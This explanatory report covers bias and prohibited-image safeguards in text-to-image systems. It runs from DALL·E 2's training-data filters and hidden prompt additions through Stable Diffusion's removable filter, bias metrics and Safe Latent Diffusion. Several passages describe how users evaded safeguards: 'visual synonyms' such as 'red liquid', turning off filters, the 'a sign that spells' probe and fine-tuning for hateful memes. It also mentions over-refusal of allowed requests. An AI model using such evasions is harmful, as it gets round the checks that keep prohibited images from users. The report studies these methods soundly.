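# Harmful and stereotyped images from text-to-image systems, and whether developers' filters have reduced them

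## How text-to-image systems work and how their harms are counted

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E, the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion, the image models in Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok. Since these systems reached a wide public in 2022, they have drawn two main complaints. Users have obtained pictures that the developers' own rules forbid, such as sexual images of real people. Ordinary requests have also returned stereotypes, such as only men in response to repeated requests for a doctor. Developers responded by adding filters and corrections at several points between the training data and the user's screen. Whether those measures worked depends on what each one can affect and on how the harms are counted.

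### From noise to picture

Most text-to-image systems use a diffusion model. The developer collects hundreds of millions of captioned images, largely from the web, adds varying amounts of random noise to them, and trains a neural network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, guided by the prompt at every step, until a picture emerges.

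*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on bias in these systems, divides them into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, a second network denoises a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Bias can enter at each part. An encoder that associates "doctor" mainly with men narrows the range of likely images before denoising starts, and compression tuned to the most common faces can lose detail in rarer ones.

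Some newer systems do not use diffusion. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, which means it builds a picture as a sequence of pieces, predicting each from the ones before it. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results.) The difference matters less for stereotypes than one might expect, because both designs learn from existing images which details tend to go together.

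What a model learns from its training data matters because prompts leave out many details that an image has to show. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) gives the example of "a man counting money in a car", which does not specify the currency or which side the steering wheel is on. Similarly, a prompt can mention a doctor without specifying gender, but a photorealistic portrait usually cannot leave it out. The model must "fill in the blanks", as *A Friendly Face* (2023) puts it, with whatever cultural knowledge it took from its training data.

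In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million appearances of people in a public collection of 400 million web images. They then counted how often men and women appeared alongside particular categories of person in the captions. A simple linear fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which is a large share for such a crude predictor.

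The way people write captions also strengthens the default. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In Stable Diffusion's training data, captions named the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics. An image captioned only "mechanic" therefore usually shows a man. Researchers call a prompt neutral if it names no gender, race or age, but the training captions most similar to it are these unmarked ones, and the images they describe are far from balanced.

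### Where a developer can intervene

Developers can start limiting harmful images before training by using a training-data filter, a classifier that removes unwanted images, usually violent or sexual ones, from the collected data. A model trained on few such images is worse at generating them, and remains so even if someone later removes every other safeguard. OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2 this way and chose to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

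Filters do not remove data evenly across groups. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined another common type of filter, which keeps images that closely match their captions. The filter excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates and favoured material from Western countries, although it was not designed to do either.

Reweighting is one way to correct this. In OpenAI's example, a collection of images is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The remaining images are two-thirds cats, so a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Counting each remaining dog twice during training restores the balance. For real data, where nobody can list all the relevant categories, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and weighted each image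 by the odds that it came from the unfiltered one. An image with an estimated 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

This restores the proportions of the unfiltered web, including their original skew. To move away from those proportions, a developer has to train the model further on examples chosen for that purpose. This training can change the model's defaults, but someone must first decide what the new defaults should be.

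The remaining interventions leave the image model unchanged and act on its inputs or outputs. In a chat product, the user sends requests to a language model, which can either call the image generator or refuse. OpenAI describes this chat refusal as the first line of defence for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's tests, adding chat refusals to its other filters let fewer forbidden images through but also blocked more requests that the policy allows, a problem called over-refusal.

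A prompt filter, which is separate from the image model, uses classifiers or lists of blocked words to check a request before the model generates an image. It takes little computation but is fairly easy to get around. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce images resembling something forbidden, such as "red liquid" for blood. A prompt filter also cannot catch an innocent request that produces an indecent image.

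With prompt rewriting, the system changes the user's words before generating the image. OpenAI used it against both kinds of harm in DALL·E 3, where ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and added descriptions of people when the user had given none. Of the measures applied after training, only this one can deliberately change who appears. It overrides the model's associations for one request at a time, but they remain in the model. In one of OpenAI's own examples, the prompt described a guitarist as Asian and gave no ethnicity for the violinist alongside, and the violinist came out looking Asian too. The effect disappeared when "African" replaced "Asian" in the prompt. Early versions of the rewriting also went too far, sometimes adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that were not human.

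Finally, an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Because it examines the picture itself, it can catch content that an evasive prompt concealed. However, OpenAI found that its classifier missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive, and improved it by pasting patches of sexual imagery into innocuous pictures as training examples. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more recent version, in which a model trained to reason about content policy examines the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture.

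### Why an output filter cannot catch a skew

An output filter checks each image separately, so it cannot detect a skew that appears only across a set of images. Suppose a thousand people ask for a photo of a doctor and every image shows a man. The filter correctly allows each one, since no policy forbids a picture of a male doctor, and a more accurate filter would do the same.

It makes more sense to correct a skew, such as too many male doctors, before the image is generated, through the training data, further training or rewriting the user's prompt. A filter could in principle use a running tally of past images, but it would then have to reject, say, the six-hundredth male doctor because of the earlier images, even though the user may have asked for only one picture.

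Prohibited images and stereotypes require different evidence. A single image that the developer's policy forbids is enough to show that the safeguards failed. Showing that a system stereotypes doctors as men requires an audit, in which outsiders send the system many requests and classify the images it returns, because one image of a male doctor is not evidence of a pattern.

The separation is not clean. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, which OpenAI saw most clearly in images of women. An output filter can block each of those pictures without recording that images of women were suggestive more often. Filters can also treat people unequally. Smith and colleagues call this censorship bias, and cite a user who asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder and was told that the request might break the content policy. Counting men and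 women does not detect depiction bias, which is a difference in how people are shown (their pose, activity, age or dress) when the prompt already specifies who they are.

### What the numbers measure

The main measure for prohibited images is the share of test requests that result in the user being shown one. OpenAI calls this "Unsafe Generation Presented" and sorts every test into one of three outcomes: the system made a safe picture, blocked an unsafe one, or showed an unsafe one. OpenAI wrote the test prompts to provoke violations and warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic, so the result cannot be used to estimate the share of pictures on the live service that break the rules. The measure should also be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, because a system that refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

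For stereotypes the simplest measure is group share, the percentage of pictures that show women, say, or people who appear Black. Developers and researchers also want to know how varied the pictures are, and for that OpenAI uses Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability borrowed from information theory. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of k groups, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

where an empty group contributes nothing. Dividing by log k keeps the result between 0, when everyone belongs to one group, and 1, when all groups are equally common.

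The result depends heavily on which pictures go into the calculation. Take ten pictures of "a doctor", all men, and ten of "a nurse", all women. Pool the twenty and the shares are 50% and 50%, so the entropy is 1, the best possible score. Calculate it within each prompt and it is 0 both times, the worst possible. Only the second answer registers the stereotype. (OpenAI bases its published entropy figures on sets of images made from the same prompt.)

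Other measures can go wrong in the same way. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, score each prompt from −1 (every clear picture shows a woman) to +1 (every one shows a man). The doctors get +1 and the nurses −1, so a plain average is 0, which wrongly suggests no bias. To score a whole model, they therefore ignore the sign. They take the difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt as a fraction of the total, then average these fractions over all prompts. This gives the doctors and nurses together a score of 1, the maximum bias.

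Pooling results across systems can also mislead, by making large, opposite skews look like a mild one. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images of an unspecified person with two commercial models. Women made up 93.7% of the images from Google's model and 29.4% of those from OpenAI's, but 61.5% of the combined set.

Alongside entropy, OpenAI reports the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, which is the proportion of prompts that give more than one gender, or more than one race, in 20 attempts. This test is lenient, because a prompt that gives 19 men and one woman passes even though its entropy is only about 0.29. A system that draws a woman one time in ten will pass on nearly nine prompts out of ten.

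### Compared with what?

To judge whether a group's share of generated images is biased, researchers must compare it with a baseline, and they use at least three. One is equal shares, under which half of all doctors shown would be women. Another is workforce statistics, which reflect the profession as it is, usually in the United States because its figures are the easiest to get. A third is world population, which suits a product with users everywhere. *BiasIG* (2026), a test suite for social bias, lists both United Nations population figures and US employment data among its references, and *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) adds European and international labour statistics.

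The choice of comparison can determine whether a model appears biased. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures the distance between the racial make-up of generated pictures and US Census data. The models did relatively well at drawing software developers by this measure, because they showed few Black and Hispanic people and the profession employs few. The same pictures would have looked badly skewed if compared with equal shares for each racial group. The paper acknowledges that its measure "requires assumptions about the desired distribution".

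Those who favour matching workforce figures can argue that pictures should resemble the world, and that an even split misinforms people about professions that are far from even. The counterargument is that pictures also shape beliefs. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images changed people's sense of how common a group was, and on that view a system that faithfully copies today's workforce helps to preserve it. They find that researchers have left both targets "largely undefended", and add that a system can hit 50/50 and still serve one group worse.

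OpenAI doesn't name a correct balance and hopes eventually to tailor results to the user's location. But measuring balance by entropy favors equal shares, because they get the highest score. A system that exactly matched a profession that is 90% women would score only 0.47. OpenAI does say that it expects neither extreme.

Researchers also compare generated images with the training data to test whether the model makes a skew worse. Amplification means that the generated images are more skewed than whatever they are compared with. Seshadri and colleagues measure how far the generated share of women is from 50%, then subtract how far the training share is from 50%. In their example, women were 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion generated and 25% of the engineers in its training images, so the amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points. But women were also 10% of the engineers in training images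 whose captions did not mention gender, and compared with those images the amplification is zero. Across 62 occupations, average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 when they used only training captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender.

Smith and colleagues cite the engineer result as a case of amplification but leave out the second half, which Seshadri and colleagues thought was the important one. That half changes the diagnosis from a model that exaggerates its data to one that copies an unrepresentative part of it, though the pictures are just as skewed.

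The firmest findings hold under any reasonable comparison. In Balestri's images of an unspecified person, for example, 96% appeared white, a far higher share than in the population of the United States, let alone the world.

### Who does the labelling

Most large audits use automatic classifiers, rather than people, to label what each picture shows. The classifiers record apparent gender or race, which is all that can be recorded for a generated person, since there is no real person who could correct the label. Most classifiers also have only two gender categories.

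Automatic gender detectors also make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues had people label 6,000 generated images and ran seven detectors on the same set. In about one image in eight, the human labellers could not settle on a gender because the image showed no visible face, several people, or nobody. Some detectors assigned a gender anyway. Another, designed to be cautious, rejected four-fifths of the clear images and overstated one model's bias by 27%, enough to change which model looked more biased.

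The detectors also mislabel women as men more often than the reverse. FairFace, one of the better detectors, correctly labeled 98.7% of the men and 88.3% of the women. At those rates, it would label a set with equal numbers of men and women as 55% male. An error of that size hardly matters when nine pictures in ten show men, but it could account for all of a five-point gap between two systems.

Race is harder to label, even for people. When Girrbach and colleagues asked two annotators to label the same photographs, their agreement on perceived race or ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The classifier agreed with the humans almost as well, at 0.638. Much of the confusion was between white, Latino and Middle Eastern faces, and between East Asian and Southeast Asian ones, so small measured differences between those groups are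 not very reliable.

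## 2021 to 2022: DALL·E 2's filters and the promise of more diverse images

OpenAI was filtering training images before it built DALL·E 2. In December 2021 it published GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, and let anyone download a small version. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off its prompt and output filters, so the main safeguard had to be in the training data. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe removing every picture of people they could find, along with violent images and hate symbols.

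The researchers checked the classifier that looked for people by going through a sample of 1,024 images, and found no people in the ones it had passed. A sample of this size cannot rule out a miss rate of about 0.3%, which could leave hundreds of thousands of pictures of people in a collection of several hundred million. Still, the filter seems to have worked in practice, since the researchers tried to make the released model draw people and never got a recognizable human.

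The filtered model still produced stereotyped images. It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and its pictures of "a religious place" tended to look like churches. Filtering also made it worse at drawing an orange triangle or a recycling symbol, probably because the model had fewer images to learn from.

OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to draw people, so it could not remove every image of people from the training data. It still filtered the data, but targeted two categories, graphic violence and sexual content.

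### How OpenAI built the classifiers

OpenAI began by defining each category and collecting a few hundred example images, some that fit the definition and some that did not. A classifier trained on so few images makes many mistakes, so most of the work was finding those mistakes and having people label similar images.

Some of the classifier's mistakes were false alarms. To find them, OpenAI set it to flag almost anything that might be violent or sexual, and people then labelled the flagged images. Most turned out to be harmless, so the labellers saw relatively little disturbing material. OpenAI used their labels to train the classifier not to flag harmless images.

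Reviewing the images that the classifier flagged could not reveal the violent or sexual images it missed. To find those, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back a different part of the labelled images as a test. The classifiers tended to miss some of the held-back images that people had marked as violent or sexual. OpenAI then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, and people labelled the results.

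OpenAI then set the finished classifiers to catch as much as possible and ran them over the whole collection of hundreds of millions of images. This removed about 5% of the images, or at least ten million. OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images did not break its content policy.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the unfiltered images and one on the filtered ones. When asked for explicit or graphic pictures, the model trained on filtered images generally produced milder ones. OpenAI gave no figures for the difference, and the test used GLIDE models, so it is indirect evidence about DALL·E 2.

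### Fewer women

The same comparison showed a side effect of the filtering that OpenAI had not expected. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew men almost exclusively.

OpenAI suggested two causes. Even if the original collection had about as many women as men, it may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, so a filter for sexual content would remove more images of women. The classifiers themselves may also have been biased, for instance because of how OpenAI had defined the categories.

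The filters examined only the images, but each image had a caption, so OpenAI could check the filters' effect by counting how often particular words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent.

OpenAI then reweighted the remaining images to undo the shift. For example, suppose 1,000 captions contain "woman" and 1,000 contain "man".

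| | "woman" | "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Captions before filtering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Captions after filtering | 860 | 940 |
| Weight for each remaining caption | 1/0.86 ≈ 1.163 | 1/0.94 ≈ 1.064 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

During training, each remaining image of a woman would count about 9% more than one of a man, so the two groups would have equal influence again.

The real system assigned weights to images rather than words, and OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier that set those weights simple. A very accurate classifier would have corrected nothing, because it would have learned the filter's rule, recognized every remaining image as one that had passed, and given them all the same weight. A simpler one detects only broad categories, such as pictures of women, and gives more weight to those that the filter had reduced.

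When OpenAI counted the captions again with these weights, the 14% drop for "woman" had shrunk to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" had become a 1% rise. In the example above, that would be 990 captions for "woman" and 1,010 for "man". This is fairly good evidence that the method repaired the data, because OpenAI had calculated the weights from the images without using the captions. The evidence about the model's pictures is weaker. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved "much more closely" like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had already found, but OpenAI did not publish a count of the men and women in the pictures.

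OpenAI later loosened its broad data filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women.

### A small shift in the data and a large one in the pictures

In the worked example, filtering lowers the share of captions about women from 50% to 47.8% (860 out of 1,800). That drop of about two percentage points seems far too small to turn "more men than women" into almost no women.

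One possible explanation is that OpenAI's caption counts missed the relevant images. The counts are totals for the whole collection and include only captions that contain the word "woman" or "man". Seshadri and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion's training data that people often leave gender out of a caption when it is what they expect. If the filter removed many pictures of women captioned only "ceo" or "executive", OpenAI's counts would not have shown the loss.

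Another possibility involves guidance, the technique that makes a picture follow its prompt closely. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. Nichol and colleagues noticed that this also exaggerated the model's biases. Their pictures of "a religious place", for example, looked even more like churches with guidance.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect could be. If men and women are equally common in the training images overall, but 70% of the CEOs are men, then a CEO is about 2.3 times as likely to be a man as a woman. Guidance at a strength of 3, a setting used for many of GLIDE's sample pictures, roughly cubes that ratio to 12.7, so about 93% of the generated CEOs would be men.

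But guidance would magnify only some changes in the data. If the filter removed women at the same rate from every kind of image, the share of men among the generated CEOs would barely move, because guidance exaggerates how CEOs differ from people in general, and women would have become rarer in both groups. If the filter instead removed women specifically from pictures of CEOs, reducing their share of the CEOs in the training images from 30% to 20%, the same calculation would give about 98% men.

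The change in the pictures may also have been smaller than it sounds. OpenAI did not report how many pictures of CEOs it looked at, or how many men the unfiltered model had drawn. It wrote that the caption counts confirmed on a large scale what it had seen in the pictures. The counts do confirm the direction of the change, since the filter removed more women than men, but they do not account for its size.

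### What OpenAI admitted at launch

When OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group of users in April 2022, it published a document on the system's risks and limitations. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reproduced two sets of pictures from it, of lawyers and flight attendants, as examples of gender and racial bias that OpenAI already knew about. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* described others, in which the prompt "CEO" produced only white-looking men in business suits, while "nurse" and "personal assistant" produced women.

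OpenAI wrote in the document that DALL·E 2 had inherited biases from its training data and that its images "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes". It called the analysis preliminary and offered no solution. Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, told Vox that nobody in the industry had a "foolproof answer" to bias and that much of the work for now was telling users openly what remained wrong. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, said a more basic problem was that the field had no agreed way to measure bias.

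OpenAI limited who could use the system instead of correcting its biases. Before the launch, it had asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. About 400 people had access at first. OpenAI also asked them not to share realistic pictures that included faces, which kept biased portraits from spreading but did not change the images DALL·E 2 produced.

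The early figures on prohibited images were encouraging. Jang (2022) reported for OpenAI in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made more than 3 million images by May 18. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those. That is fewer than 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 downloaded or shared images, or at most about 450 in total if users had downloaded or shared every image.

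But the rate leaves out violations that nobody flagged and prohibited images that users saw but did not keep. It also covers at most a few thousand people, whom OpenAI had let in gradually and who had agreed to its rules. By September, more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). The May figures are a poor guide to what this much larger group would ask for.

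### "12x more likely"

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced a technique meant to make DALL·E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". This goal was more ambitious than that of the reweighting, which was meant only to restore the filtered data to the balance of the unfiltered web.

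The only figure in the announcement came from an internal evaluation, in which users were "12x more likely" to say that DALL·E's images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Two days later, OpenAI said in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from its waiting list. It again listed the technique among its safety measures, this time with "CEO" as the example.

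OpenAI measured people's opinions of the pictures. This is a reasonable measure, since users can find a system's pictures uniform even when a count would show they are diverse. But OpenAI did not publish a count of who appeared in the pictures, the number of people it asked, the wording of the question or the prompts used to make the pictures.

The missing details could considerably change what the result means. DALL·E returned four pictures for each prompt. If the participants judged all four together, they might have said yes to a set with three white men and one Black woman. If they judged pictures pooled from many prompts, they might also have said yes to a set of male CEOs and female nurses.

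The 12-fold increase is also hard to interpret without the starting percentage. If 2% of users said yes before the change, then 24% did afterwards, and about three-quarters still did not see diverse pictures. If 8% said yes before, then 96% did afterwards, and the problem had nearly disappeared by this measure.

A share cannot exceed 100%, so a twelvefold increase means the starting share was at most about 8.3%. On the natural reading of OpenAI's claim, at least eleven in twelve users had not seen people of diverse backgrounds in DALL·E 2's pictures during its first three months.

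### How users found the added words

OpenAI did not explain the technique, and users began working it out the same day. In *A Sign That Spells*, Offert and Phan (2022) recount that the Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The system returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words to the end of some prompts. Because his prompt stopped where the sign's text should have been, an added word became the text.

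New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Zhang asked for a person holding "a sign that says" and got a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". When he asked for a pixel art version, he got a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". In both images the word matched the person, as expected if the theory is right, because the same added word would affect both the sign and the person holding it.

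*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's technical paper on DALL·E 2, says that the model struggled to produce coherent text even when a prompt asked for it. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that such text was rare unless the words were in the prompt. The model was therefore unlikely to have produced "BLACK" without the word in the prompt, and much less likely to have repeatedly produced words for race and gender that way.

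An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population".

If the system did this for every such prompt, and the model followed the added words, about half of all firefighters would be women. Baio's results suggested that it changed only some prompts. The user experiments could not show how many, because people posted their most striking pictures and did not keep a tally. If the model drew women 5% of the time on its own and OpenAI changed half of the prompts, women would appear in about 28% of the pictures, which is a large improvement but still well below their share of the world's population.

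### Did it matter that the model was the same?

According to The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, the prompt "CEO" produced almost nothing but white men before the update and a much more varied set of images afterwards. Offert and Phan, who were otherwise highly critical, agreed that a user comparing images from before and after would have seen "a concrete improvement".

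They objected that OpenAI had changed users' prompts and not the model itself. In their view, white people remained the default in DALL·E 2, and the hidden keywords concealed this just as OpenAI was turning the system into a commercial product. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford similarly called the technique a "sticking plaster" in New Scientist, because it did nothing about the culture that had produced the training data.

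Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, also called it a "band-aid" but told The Daily Beast that it was better than nothing. Fiesler argued that people see the pictures, not the model, so if the harm comes from seeing only white male CEOs, more varied pictures reduce it whatever happens inside the system. Fiesler responded "what's wrong with reflecting a better world than what we have?" to those who asked why AI should not simply reflect reality.

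Fiesler has the stronger argument about what users saw. A person who asks for a CEO and gets a woman sees a different picture, whether the change came from new training or from a word added to the prompt. But the added words changed only race and gender, and only when the system recognized that a prompt described a person without specifying those traits. The model's other associations with CEOs and nurses stayed the same.

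The secrecy is harder to defend, because users did not know that the system was changing their requests, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell how often it did so or how well it worked. New Scientist asked for access to run its own tests, and OpenAI declined. Outside researchers who did test DALL·E found what Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) called "substantial biases", despite the guardrails OpenAI said it had put in place.

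## 2022 to 2024: Stable Diffusion and filters that users can remove

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion on August 22, 2022, five weeks after OpenAI announced its technique for generating more diverse pictures. DALL·E 2 ran on OpenAI's computers, so every request went through OpenAI's filters. Stable Diffusion was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download it, change it and run it on their own computer. It came with an output filter, but anyone running the model could turn it off.

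OpenAI had faced the same problem with the small version of GLIDE, and had dealt with it by removing people from the training data. Stable Diffusion's developers removed much less. They trained it on a part of LAION-5B with 2.32 billion English captions. LAION-5B is a public list of links to captioned web images, compiled by the German nonprofit LAION. LAION had labelled the images that might be inappropriate but left them in, so that each developer could decide whether to use them. Stable Diffusion's developers chose to keep them, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). As a result, the optional filter was the main safeguard against inappropriate images.

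### What the filter checked

The filter compares each finished picture with a fixed list of concepts considered "not safe for work". The developers intentionally kept the list hidden, according to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the filter targeted sexual content and ignored violence. Users who left the filter on could therefore still get violent pictures, and the documentation gave them little warning.

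The filter also blocked many acceptable pictures. Schramowski and colleagues thought it good enough for warning users but did not use it in their own measurements because of its high false positive rate (*Safe Latent Diffusion*, 2023, supplement). These false positives give people who aren't seeking prohibited images a reason to turn the filter off.

Users could avoid the filter without downloading the model. Schramowski and colleagues tested Lexica, a website that had recently started generating images, with examples they knew the filter would withhold. The site produced the pictures, apparently without restrictions. Each website could set its own rules for Stable Diffusion, whereas one company set the rules for all DALL·E 2 users.

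### How often the model drew unsafe pictures

Schramowski and colleagues built a set of 4,703 test prompts, called I2P for "inappropriate image prompts", to measure what Stable Diffusion produced without any safeguards. They took the prompts from Lexica's collection of prompts written by real users. They searched for images matching each of 26 keywords related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images or illegal activity, and kept the prompts used to generate up to 250 images per keyword.

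They then generated ten pictures per prompt with version 1.4 of the model and checked them with two automatic classifiers, one for inappropriate content in general and one for nudity. The classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

These rates are high, but the researchers had picked prompts whose earlier pictures resembled the unwanted content, so the figures do not apply to ordinary use. The classifiers were also overcautious, with a false positive rate that the researchers put at roughly 9%. If the classifiers caught every inappropriate picture and also flagged 9% of the acceptable ones, the true share of inappropriate pictures would be about 33%.

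An automatic toxicity tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, and its scores were only weakly related to whether the pictures were inappropriate. A prompt filter that looked for offensive words would have let nearly all of these requests through.

A second study, *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023), compared Stable Diffusion with three other models. It gave each model three sets of harmful prompts, drawn from the forum 4chan and from Lexica, and one set of harmless captions describing everyday objects. A classifier the researchers built labelled 14.56% of all the images unsafe, meaning sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. Stable Diffusion had the highest share of unsafe images, at 18.92%.

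The averages mix harmful and harmless prompts, so they depend on how many of each the researchers used. Qu reports the results separately in a summary of the work, *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models* (2023). Harmful prompts produced unsafe images between 15.83% and 50.56% of the time, and harmless prompts did so 0.5% of the time. The 0.5% rate is small enough that classifier mistakes could explain much of it.

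The study labels the safest of the four models, at 7.16%, "DALL-E 2". Qu describes all four models as open-source, but OpenAI never released DALL·E 2's files, so the researchers were probably testing someone else's reconstruction of it. The result is therefore probably not evidence that OpenAI's filters worked.

Qu and colleagues also tested what a malicious user could do by adapting Stable Diffusion. They tried to make versions of known hateful memes that targeted a particular person or group. In one method, they trained the model further on a few chosen pictures, and 24% of the results were successful hateful variants, comparable to ones people had made by hand. A developer that runs its own service can refuse to offer this kind of training, but Stability AI could not stop people from doing it with model files they already had.

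### Steering the model away from unwanted content

Schramowski and colleagues also proposed a safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion, which acts while the picture is forming. It extends guidance, which already uses one prediction with the prompt and one without. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, made with a list of unwanted concepts such as "violence", "nudity" and "cruelty", and pushes the picture away from it. In simplified notation, the model uses

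ε = ε₀ + s(εₚ − ε₀ − γ), with γ = μ(εᵤ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the noise predicted without text, εₚ is the noise predicted with the user's prompt, and εᵤ is the noise predicted with the unwanted concepts. The number s sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Without γ, the formula is ordinary guidance.

The factor μ limits where the method changes the image. The model calculates it separately for each part of the compressed image and sets it to zero where the prompt is not moving the image towards the unwanted concepts. A landscape should therefore look much as it would without the method. The method can also start after several steps, when the overall composition has formed, so that only details change.

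The researchers tested four strengths. The weakest could remove superficial blood but not severe injuries. For a prompt that would have produced a nude, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress. The classifiers flagged the following shares of the I2P pictures:

| Setting | All categories | Sexual | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39% | 35% | 43% |
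| Weak | 29% | 23% | 36% |
| Medium | 19% | 14% | 23% |
| Strong | 13% | 9% | 17% |
| Maximum | 9% | 6% | 14% |

The maximum setting reduced the number of flagged pictures by more than three-quarters. The classifiers still flagged 9% of pictures, but this is about the same as their false positive rate, so most of those pictures may have been acceptable.

The average obscures some prompts that keep producing flagged pictures despite steering. The researchers estimated the results for the worst prompt among 25 that a user might try. The classifiers would flag 96% of its pictures without steering and 60% at the maximum setting. Either steering fails on some prompts or the classifiers keep misjudging certain subjects, and the figures don't show which.

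Steering seems to have reduced image quality only slightly, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. They write that users slightly preferred the steered pictures, but they base this on the roughly 63% of judgments that either favoured the steered picture or called a tie. If 30% of the judgments were ties, 33% would have preferred the steered picture and 37% the original. An automatic image-quality score, where lower is better, also worsened from 14.43 to 18.76 at the maximum setting.

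Safe Latent Diffusion is useful to someone trying to prevent unwanted pictures, such as the operator of a children's website. But like the output filter, it works only if the person running the model chooses to use it.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the users who objected

In November 2022 Stability AI moved the safeguard into the model itself, by removing sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0.

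The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, argued that it made no sense to release a model trained on both sexual content and images of children, and that no critic had given a comprehensible reason for doing so. A model can combine things it has learned from separate pictures, so it can generate sexual images of children without having seen any in training. Removing either sexual content or images of children from the training data addresses this directly.

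Many users were angry. Artnet News quoted one on the Stable Diffusion Discord server who complained of "censorship" and asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes pornographic images, told The Decoder that AI tools should be as unrestricted as an artist's brush. But unlike a brush, Stable Diffusion gives its users the ability to make photorealistic pictures of real people.

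Users were also angry that the new version was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists, and they suspected that Stability had filtered those out too. Mostaque said that it had not, and that the difference came from how the new version encoded text, according to Fortune (2022). In December Stability released version 2.1 with a looser filter, conceding that the previous one had removed too many pictures of people.

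Schramowski and colleagues provide some evidence of how well the stricter filter worked. They had used version 1.4 to generate 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, with prompts such as "Japanese body" and "Nigerian body". On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, but for Japan more than 75% did. The training data had a similar skew. Among the 100 images that best matched "Japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

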